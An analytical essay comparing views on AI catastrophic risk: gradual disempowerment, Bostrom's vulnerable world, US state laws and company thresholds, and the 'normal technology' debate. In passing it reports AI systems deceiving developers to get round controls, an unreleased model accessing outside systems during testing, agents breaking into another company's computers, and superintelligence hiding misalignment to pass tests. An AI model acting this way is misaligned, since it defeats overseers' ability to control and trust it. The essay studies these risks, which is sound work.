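Humans could gradually lose control to AI without anyone plotting it. A manager who replaces a clerk with a cheaper, perfectly obedient AI system is making a sensible decision, and one who refuses may lose business to a competitor who doesn't. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI could therefore lead to human disempowerment or extinction even if we prevent it from seeking power.

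Earlier automation didn't have this effect. When power looms replaced hand weavers, the mills still needed people to tend the looms. The argument applies only if AI becomes the better substitute in almost every role, including any new ones it creates. That is a much stronger assumption than any in Kasirzadeh's story.

### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages, and its ruler cares only about revenue. If he spends $10 billion on schools and clinics, workers become healthier and more skilled, and wage taxes rise by a fifth, or $12 billion, so he pays for them. He also tries not to provoke a general strike, because a month of it would cost him $5 billion in wage taxes alone.

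AI then takes over most paid work. Wage taxes fall to $6 billion, while taxes on AI companies bring total revenue up to $200 billion. The same schools and clinics still raise wage taxes by a fifth, but a fifth is now only $1.2 billion. A month-long strike costs the government half a billion, or 0.25% of the year's revenue. The government has twice as much revenue as before and could treat its citizens better than ever, but it would lose very little by neglecting them.

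Most governments have better motives than this ruler, but part of their behaviour doesn't depend on good motives. The example isolates that part, which AI would remove.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource instead of taxing its people, and often gives them little say as a result. Norway is one exception. It has had a large oil income for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. AI could be worse than oil in one respect, because a rentier government still needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI might replace them as well.

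Kulveit and colleagues argue that the natural remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden of protecting people from the economy to the state. There is plenty of money for it in the example, but citizens who live on a government payment can't threaten to withhold their work. They have to hope that the state stays generous while it needs them less and less. They could still vote, but the companies that paid most of the taxes could spend heavily on lobbying, and their products might write much of what voters read. Companies could use that influence to remove the rules that limited their economic power, then use the extra profits to gain more influence.

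Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction. Keeping billions of people alive and well takes a great deal of land and energy, and a fully automated economy could use both for something else.

### What the argument asks of governments

If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, MIRI's main fear would be groundless, but companies would still replace their workers, and the ruler in the example would still lose his reason to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They want governments to measure how much economic activity and decision-making has passed to AI, tax AI revenues, and reserve some important decisions for people. They also want research on how to keep a whole society aligned with human interests, but concede that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

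Kasirzadeh favours central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. She wants accumulative risks overseen by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would protect less against accumulative risk than against a takeover, because the 2040 scenario could happen without superintelligence. It would offer more protection against gradual disempowerment, which requires AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

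Kasirzadeh's framing also gives ordinary social harms new importance. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". But if Kasirzadeh is right, disinformation and surveillance may be early stages of an existential catastrophe, and a regulator who reduces them now also reduces existential risk. Some critics don't want that justification, because they think present harms should come first for their own sake.

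### Whether people would resist

Both accounts describe a long decline in which people have years to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that people in these accounts hardly do. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and open conflict that have usually accompanied disruptive technology. In Jedlička's view, they therefore lack a convincing account of why societies and their institutions would fail to respond.

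Jedlička's examples of resistance to technology include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. He can imagine a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, in conflict with a movement of people who lost theirs to it. He also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere, given the European Union's stricter laws and the Chinese Communist Party's control over its economy. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction of disaster could therefore help to prevent it.

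"Only" is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate. But Jedlička is right that neither account explains in much detail how organised resistance would be defeated.

Jedlička's examples offer limited encouragement, though. The Luddites lost, and he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The writers won concessions because the studios needed writers. A strike works by withholding labour, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to lose its value. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while employers and governments still needed people. Jedlička also grants that a government might crush a revolt and become more secure as a result, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

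*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, March 2026) had already described one way institutions could fail. Sahoo imagines governments that rely on AI with roughly human-level general ability. Visible crises attract attention, so ministries keep moving their analysts from prevention to emergency work, and the people who could have forecast slower dangers leave. Rebuilding that expertise would cost more than letting AI make the decisions, so nobody rebuilds it. The AI goes on applying values that its designers chose many years before.

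In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for important problems extends this to only 25 to 35 years. Sahoo therefore recommends deliberate inefficiency, including prevention budgets that only a supermajority can change and some decisions that people must make slowly and for themselves. The figures come from a model in which lost capacity leads to further losses, so they illustrate that mechanism but don't confirm it. Sahoo also expects elections to continue without changing much, which Jedlička disputes.

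### Which harms count

If small harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, almost any harm might qualify as an existential risk, and the term would no longer help anyone set priorities. Kasirzadeh limits the hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and says that not all social risks have existential implications. But she doesn't set thresholds for telling which risks do, so nobody can yet apply the distinction.

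Her definition suggests testing whether a harm weakens society's ability to deal with other harms. A chatbot that invents a bad recipe doesn't do this, but convincing fake videos might if courts and newspapers could no longer establish what had happened. A hiring program that discriminates against women does them a serious injustice, but showing that it makes civilisation more fragile would take a further argument. This test would keep the category from covering every harm, though it would also exclude some harms that the hypothesis seemed to include.

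Social media has a longer record than AI of harms that build up through daily use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) uses that record to argue that safety tests neglect what happens over time. A platform can check every post and find nothing wrong, while the feed as a whole shows someone the same narrow range of opinion for months. Rewards also shape what people do next. Li and colleagues cite work by Brady and colleagues, who found that users became more likely to express moral outrage after others had approved of their earlier outrage.

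A chatbot could make such feedback stronger. It writes each reply for one person and may remember what that person said last week. It may also advise the same person on work, shopping and a failing marriage, and use what it learns about one subject when discussing another. Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer might pass a safety check, yet together the answers could make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation.

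The evidence on chatbots is mixed. Li and colleagues report a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated use of a sycophantic AI, one that agrees too readily, affected people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation they assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been lonelier to begin with.

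The analogy supports an early link in Kasirzadeh's chain, since it shows how a product could pass every check on its individual outputs and still do harm over months. It doesn't show that AI does so, and Li and colleagues offer the comparison only as a source of mechanisms to test. It supports the later links even less. The evidence Li and colleagues present concerns people's beliefs, behaviour and well-being, which falls far short of the collapse of a civilisation, and two decades of social media haven't caused one. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the damage is to our resilience and will show only when a large shock arrives. That may be true, but a defender could say the same if there were no damage, so the missing thresholds are a serious gap.

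### What would make the loss permanent

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the loss as "global and permanent". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose any meaningful ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions or change the arrangements that govern AI, and never again have a realistic way to regain it. It represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people have no such ability. Dependence on AI isn't enough to meet this definition. People depend on the electricity grid, for example, but can still vote out the minister in charge of it.

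Lost expertise, on which Sahoo's account relies heavily, seems a weak reason to expect the loss of control to be permanent, because people can relearn what their grandparents knew if they are free to try. Force is a better reason, since a population that regretted giving up power might be unable to take it back if AI systems ran the army and the police.

But then something has to stop control from being returned. The owners of obedient systems could refuse to return it, which would be a tyranny of a few people over everyone else, or the systems themselves could refuse, which would mean they are misaligned and pose the danger that MIRI describes. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that nobody has to refuse, because any company or country that put people back in charge would fall behind competitors that didn't. This could hold even if every AI system were obedient and every owner regretted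 giving up control, but only for as long as the competition lasted.

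## The case for targeting measurable catastrophes short of extinction

The third position is that policy should aim at measurable catastrophes. The case for it doesn't depend on whether a loss of control would be permanent or whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which nobody can find out in advance. For example, a government has reason to keep an AI-designed pathogen out of people's hands whether it would kill ten thousand people or everyone.

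Three American states have passed laws that target measurable catastrophes short of extinction, and AI companies do the same in their safety policies. The strongest theoretical support for this approach comes from Bostrom, who is better known for his work on extinction.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care.

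His main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But suppose a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made every excluded student wonder what the danger was. Governments might eventually have confiscated the batteries, but probably only after somebody had destroyed a few cities.

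Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present world order, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most actors look after their own interests, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

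Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable. In one of them (Type-1), nuclear weapons are easy to make and the residual uses them. He thinks this group plausibly includes more than one person in a million, which today would be more than 8,300 people, each able to destroy a city.

In a Type-2a case, the danger comes from powerful actors with strong incentives to cause great harm. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, whichever superpower struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being struck first could alone have made either attack. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible future source of such incentives. In a Type-2b case, the danger comes from many people who each do a little harm. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary drivers and farmers could together have ruined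 civilisation.

The remaining kind, Type-0, is an accident that would happen even if people were well coordinated. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Twelve years earlier, their predecessors had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and it was lucky that they got that calculation right.

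### Why the bar can be lower than extinction

In the main version of his hypothesis, Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts more than a decade. He also mentions a version with a higher threshold, existential catastrophe.

He chose it because he wanted to know whether staying in the present condition would be bad enough to outweigh the objections to leaving it. The argument doesn't need extinction to show that. He writes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

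The same reasoning extends to much smaller harms, although Bostrom doesn't take it that far. The bar for a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a safety programme costs a company $8 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster. It prevents an expected loss of

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year,

so it is worth having even if AI could never threaten civilisation. A world government would need a far more terrible alternative to justify it. Someone can therefore support modest rules on modest grounds and leave the argument about extinction to people who want to go further.

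Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### The surveillance his remedy requires

If the urn does contain a black ball, Bostrom sees four general ways to protect civilisation, two of which he finds weak. One of the weak ones is to stop developing technology. A complete halt would itself be a catastrophe, since permanent stagnation is on his list of existential catastrophes. He favours the more limited approach of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is called differential technological development.

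The other weak remedy is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5% or 10% of Type-1 risk, and a toy calculation shows why. Suppose a new weapon arrives and nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from 1 to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. If R people are willing to use the weapon, the chance that they are enough is

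log₁₀(R) / 5.

With 8,300 willing people, the chance is about 78%. Persuading half of them, more than 4,000 would-be mass murderers, to give up their plans would lower it to about 72%, a reduction of less than a tenth.

That leaves extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the wearer does something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and may send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

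The obvious criticism of this remedy is that a world government with a camera round every neck could establish a permanent tyranny, which both Bostrom and Ord count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concedes most of this. He writes that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Stronger domestic control may also make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax and conscript. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

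Bostrom argues that it could be too late for states to start building a surveillance system once a black ball appears, because the work would take years and they might have only days of warning. He suggests that governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he also quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. Others doubt that anyone could bring about so large a change. Bostrom's own account of nuclear disarmament partly supports them, because decades of effort by governments that all accepted the danger achieved only limited reductions.

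These objections are strong against universal surveillance but much weaker against his narrower proposals. To reduce the risk of engineered pandemics, for example, he suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Such measures protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of, but people who want policy to target measurable catastrophes accept that limit.

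### What laws and company policies count as catastrophic

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

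The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The legislature's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but not extinction, so legislators who disagreed about extinction could vote for the same bill.

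New York at first set a higher threshold than California's 50 deaths. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave the RAISE Act's threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion. But the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January replaced this with California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

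Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definition in the Senate's engrossed text. Latham & Watkins report that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026, that most of it also takes effect in January 2027, and that from 2028 the largest developers must pay for an independent audit every year.

An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold, though lawyers sometimes shorten it to "50+ deaths", as Davis Wright Tremaine did. The number looks like a convention, because an earlier draft of SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set it at 100, and the findings in the final act include no reason for 50.

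The companies' own thresholds are higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic gave similar figures when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It has since rewritten the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The policy also uses thresholds for what a model can do. One, which Anthropic clarified in April 2026, concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI research, and it includes no casualty count.

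| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, Senate text (2026) | Catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |
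| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's policy, first version (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Bostrom (2019) | Civilisational devastation | 15% of humanity killed | World GDP down by more than half for over a decade |

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without numbers. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It calls for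 "state of the art" modelling of these risks, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it doesn't define the term.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has no casualty threshold either. It sorts risks by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. The report uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs, so it classes a bioweapon as malicious use, whereas EU rules class it as a systemic risk. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is good, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first.

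### From fifty people to a billion

Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe, 1.2 billion deaths, is about 25 million times California's. A government could become very good at preventing incidents that injure 51 people and still be helpless against one that ruins civilisation.

Defenders can reply that California's threshold is a minimum, so it also covers every larger disaster. The precautions that keep a model from helping to make a pathogen are the same whether the pathogen would kill fifty people or a billion. A low threshold also gives officials something to enforce, because a court can establish that an incident injured 51 people but could hardly hear a case about the collapse of civilisation.

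The reply is sound as far as it goes, but a minimum doesn't tell a company where to put its effort. Suppose a company can afford one of two safeguards. The first cuts the yearly chance of a $1.2 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.5%. The second cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people from 0.01% to 0.005%. Both disasters exceed the legal threshold, and the first safeguard prevents a hundred times as many of them. Yet it saves an expected $6 million a year, while the second saves

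0.00005 × 100 million = 5,000 lives a year.

A company that cared only about avoiding catastrophes as the law defines them would choose the wrong threshold. SB 53 lets developers set several tiers of threshold, which would help, but doesn't require them to.

People who expect sudden extinction raise a different objection, that good behaviour by weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave, so a company could comply with every rule until the day it lost control. Defenders of the laws can point to the wider category of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such deception from a system that meant to take over.

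The category still has gaps. By Amodei's account, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did minimal damage. It would therefore qualify under the Californian definition only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke deception. Agents that openly broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count.

### Harm without an incident

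The American definitions all require a single incident. If AI-assisted criminals rob forty companies of $100 million each, they do $4 billion of damage, but it is unclear whether this counts as one incident or forty, because none of the three texts defines "single incident". Kasirzadeh's accumulated harms would be even harder to fit under these definitions. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI among risks that can arise even if no individual system misbehaves, in which case there would be no incident to report.

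Someone who accepts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis should want the laws to cover slow harms as well, because his Type-2b vulnerability consists entirely of small actions that add up to devastation.

The best argument for targeting single incidents is that a legal duty must fall on somebody. If a model helps a terrorist make nerve gas, investigators can trace what it contributed and ask whether its developer took reasonable care. Nobody can do the same for a decline in public trust that five companies and several hundred million users contributed to. Labour, competition and consumer law already deal with diffuse harms, however imperfectly, and legislators can strengthen those laws separately.

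The EU's definition is harder to apply because it is wide enough to include harm to "society as a whole". A company and a regulator could argue indefinitely about whether a given chatbot has done any such harm. California's definition is narrow and fairly clear. It may also stay narrow, because SB 53 requires yearly advice on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois texts are more flexible, since the yearly reports they require can recommend changes to any part of the law.

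### Risks that are hard to measure

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The framework therefore excludes a plausible and severe danger if nobody knows how to measure it.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead handle such risks through its terms of service, by restricting political uses and watching for violations after release. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

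OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. That is a fair reason to rank risks by severity, but it doesn't explain why a severe risk should rank lower for being hard to measure. The EU's Code lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so a framework can target measurable risks without excluding others. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices align with the Code and with California's law, while its own framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

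Measuring a harm is also easier than measuring its probability. Anyone can count 51 injured people afterwards, but deciding beforehand whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" requires a judgement, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on how to make it. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model. Huang's complaint that predictions of doom have no scientific basis therefore also applies, to some extent, to predictions of smaller catastrophes.

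In practice, companies test what a model can do and treat dangerous abilities as a warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, eWeek reported, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during testing, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause. Still, OpenAI could take both steps without any view on human extinction.

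A voluntary threshold is weak because a company can decide what happens when it crosses it. Fortune noted that under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The second company to release a dangerous model would then have to meet a lower standard than the first.

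## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither a technical breakthrough nor drastic policy. They think most of the danger and most of the protection come when people put a model to work, whereas a legal threshold for catastrophe requires developers to judge what a model might do before anyone uses it.

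Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable", and Thompson (2026) makes the same point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, still accuses them of understating AI's impact, because their arguments about slow adoption and misleading benchmarks all tend to make that impact look smaller. It would be fairer to say that they expect a transformation, but one that takes decades.

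### Why the effects would be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods (such as language models) from developing products that use them, and from adoption, when people and firms change how they work. A model can improve quickly without having much effect on the economy for years.

Those who see AI as a normal technology cite electricity as their main precedent. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity still hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line. They also had to hire, train and organise workers differently.

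Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, which the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Learning is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because they could not safely learn from millions of crashes.

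Headlines about adoption can make a technology seem more heavily used than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but time spent using it made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If workers were about as likely as other adults to use it, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it. Those figures are old, but the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters to the dispute.

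### Power and control

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters instead. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more such tool, and see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than people who use it.

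Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it would use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that power, and they have little faith in alignment as the main defence.

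Other fields already offer ways to keep AI under control. Security engineers give a program access only to the files it needs, and stock exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading automatically. Auditors can check an AI system before and during its use, designers can make its actions reversible, and a simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve decisions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful competitor. But they expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, much as supervising machines did in factories.

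"AI as Normal Technology" also makes two predictions that could prove it wrong. It predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The condition that people act against their own interests is important. Researchers have tested whether a model can get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity willingly, so a model could be excellent at raising money and still be unable to persuade a laboratory technician to hand over a virus.

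### Four routes to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment separately. They leave out military AI, a large omission in a discussion of arms races.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the companies that build and use AI should be mainly responsible for accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. An arms race can remove that reason, because a careful company may lose to a reckless one. Competition led American meatpackers and steamboat owners to neglect safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, but it lost its licence and fell behind. The outcome was worse in social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect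 some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that misuse is difficult to prevent inside the model, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. It recommends putting the main defences where the attack arrives, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, it recommends screening orders for dangerous materials. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of apocalypse, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping.

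Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the four risks. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true size is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on course either to hit or to miss, and more measurements showed which. They say a forecast of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation would settle little.

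Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misalignment would survive ordinary commercial testing. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would, they argue, never be trusted to run a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a clever system would hide its misalignment to pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

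If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, lost jobs, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press become more important than catastrophic risks. The paper says these harms resemble Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but it attributes them more to the present course of capitalism than to attackers and considers them unlikely to be existential.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to catastrophic risk is to build society's resilience in advance. They contrast this with non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or bans on publicly releasing a model's weights.

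"AI as Normal Technology" argues that non-proliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Enforcement would have to become more and more draconian. The paper also argues that, if AI is a normal technology, attempting non-proliferation would make society more fragile. If most programs relied on a few models, one flaw could affect them all, as computer worms in the 2000s spread through Microsoft Windows. Governments and companies might also neglect other defences and be unprepared when somebody stole a model's weights.

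Suppose ten companies each supply AI to a tenth of a country's hospitals, and each company's model has an independent 10% chance per year of a flaw that shuts its customers down. The chance that every hospital shuts in the same year is

0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

If a licensing scheme leaves only one supplier, with the same 10% chance of a flaw, all the hospitals shut together about once a decade. The average number of closures hasn't changed, but a country can cope with losing a tenth of its hospitals much more easily than with losing all of them.

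But suppose the flaw is a disposition to seize control, and one such model is enough to end civilisation. With a single supplier, the yearly chance of disaster is 10%. With ten, it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Real models share data and methods, so their flaws wouldn't be independent, and both differences would be smaller. Still, the same policy makes people safer from one kind of failure and less safe from the other. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise is unlikely to work here. The technologist Ramez Naam, who favours wide access to AI, writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider that preference if he believed a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

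Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whatever AI turns out to be, including a free press, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The exceptions are promoting competition, open models and a wider variety of regulators, which might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. That would work only if there were time to change course, and a government can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

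### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its scenario *AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims.

The AI Futures Project first disputes the claim that AI spreads slowly. It argues that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious customers, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites surveys finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat their objection that such surveys count anyone who uses AI at all. The AI Futures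 Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since a politician's aide might need only one session with a chatbot to set a country's tariffs.

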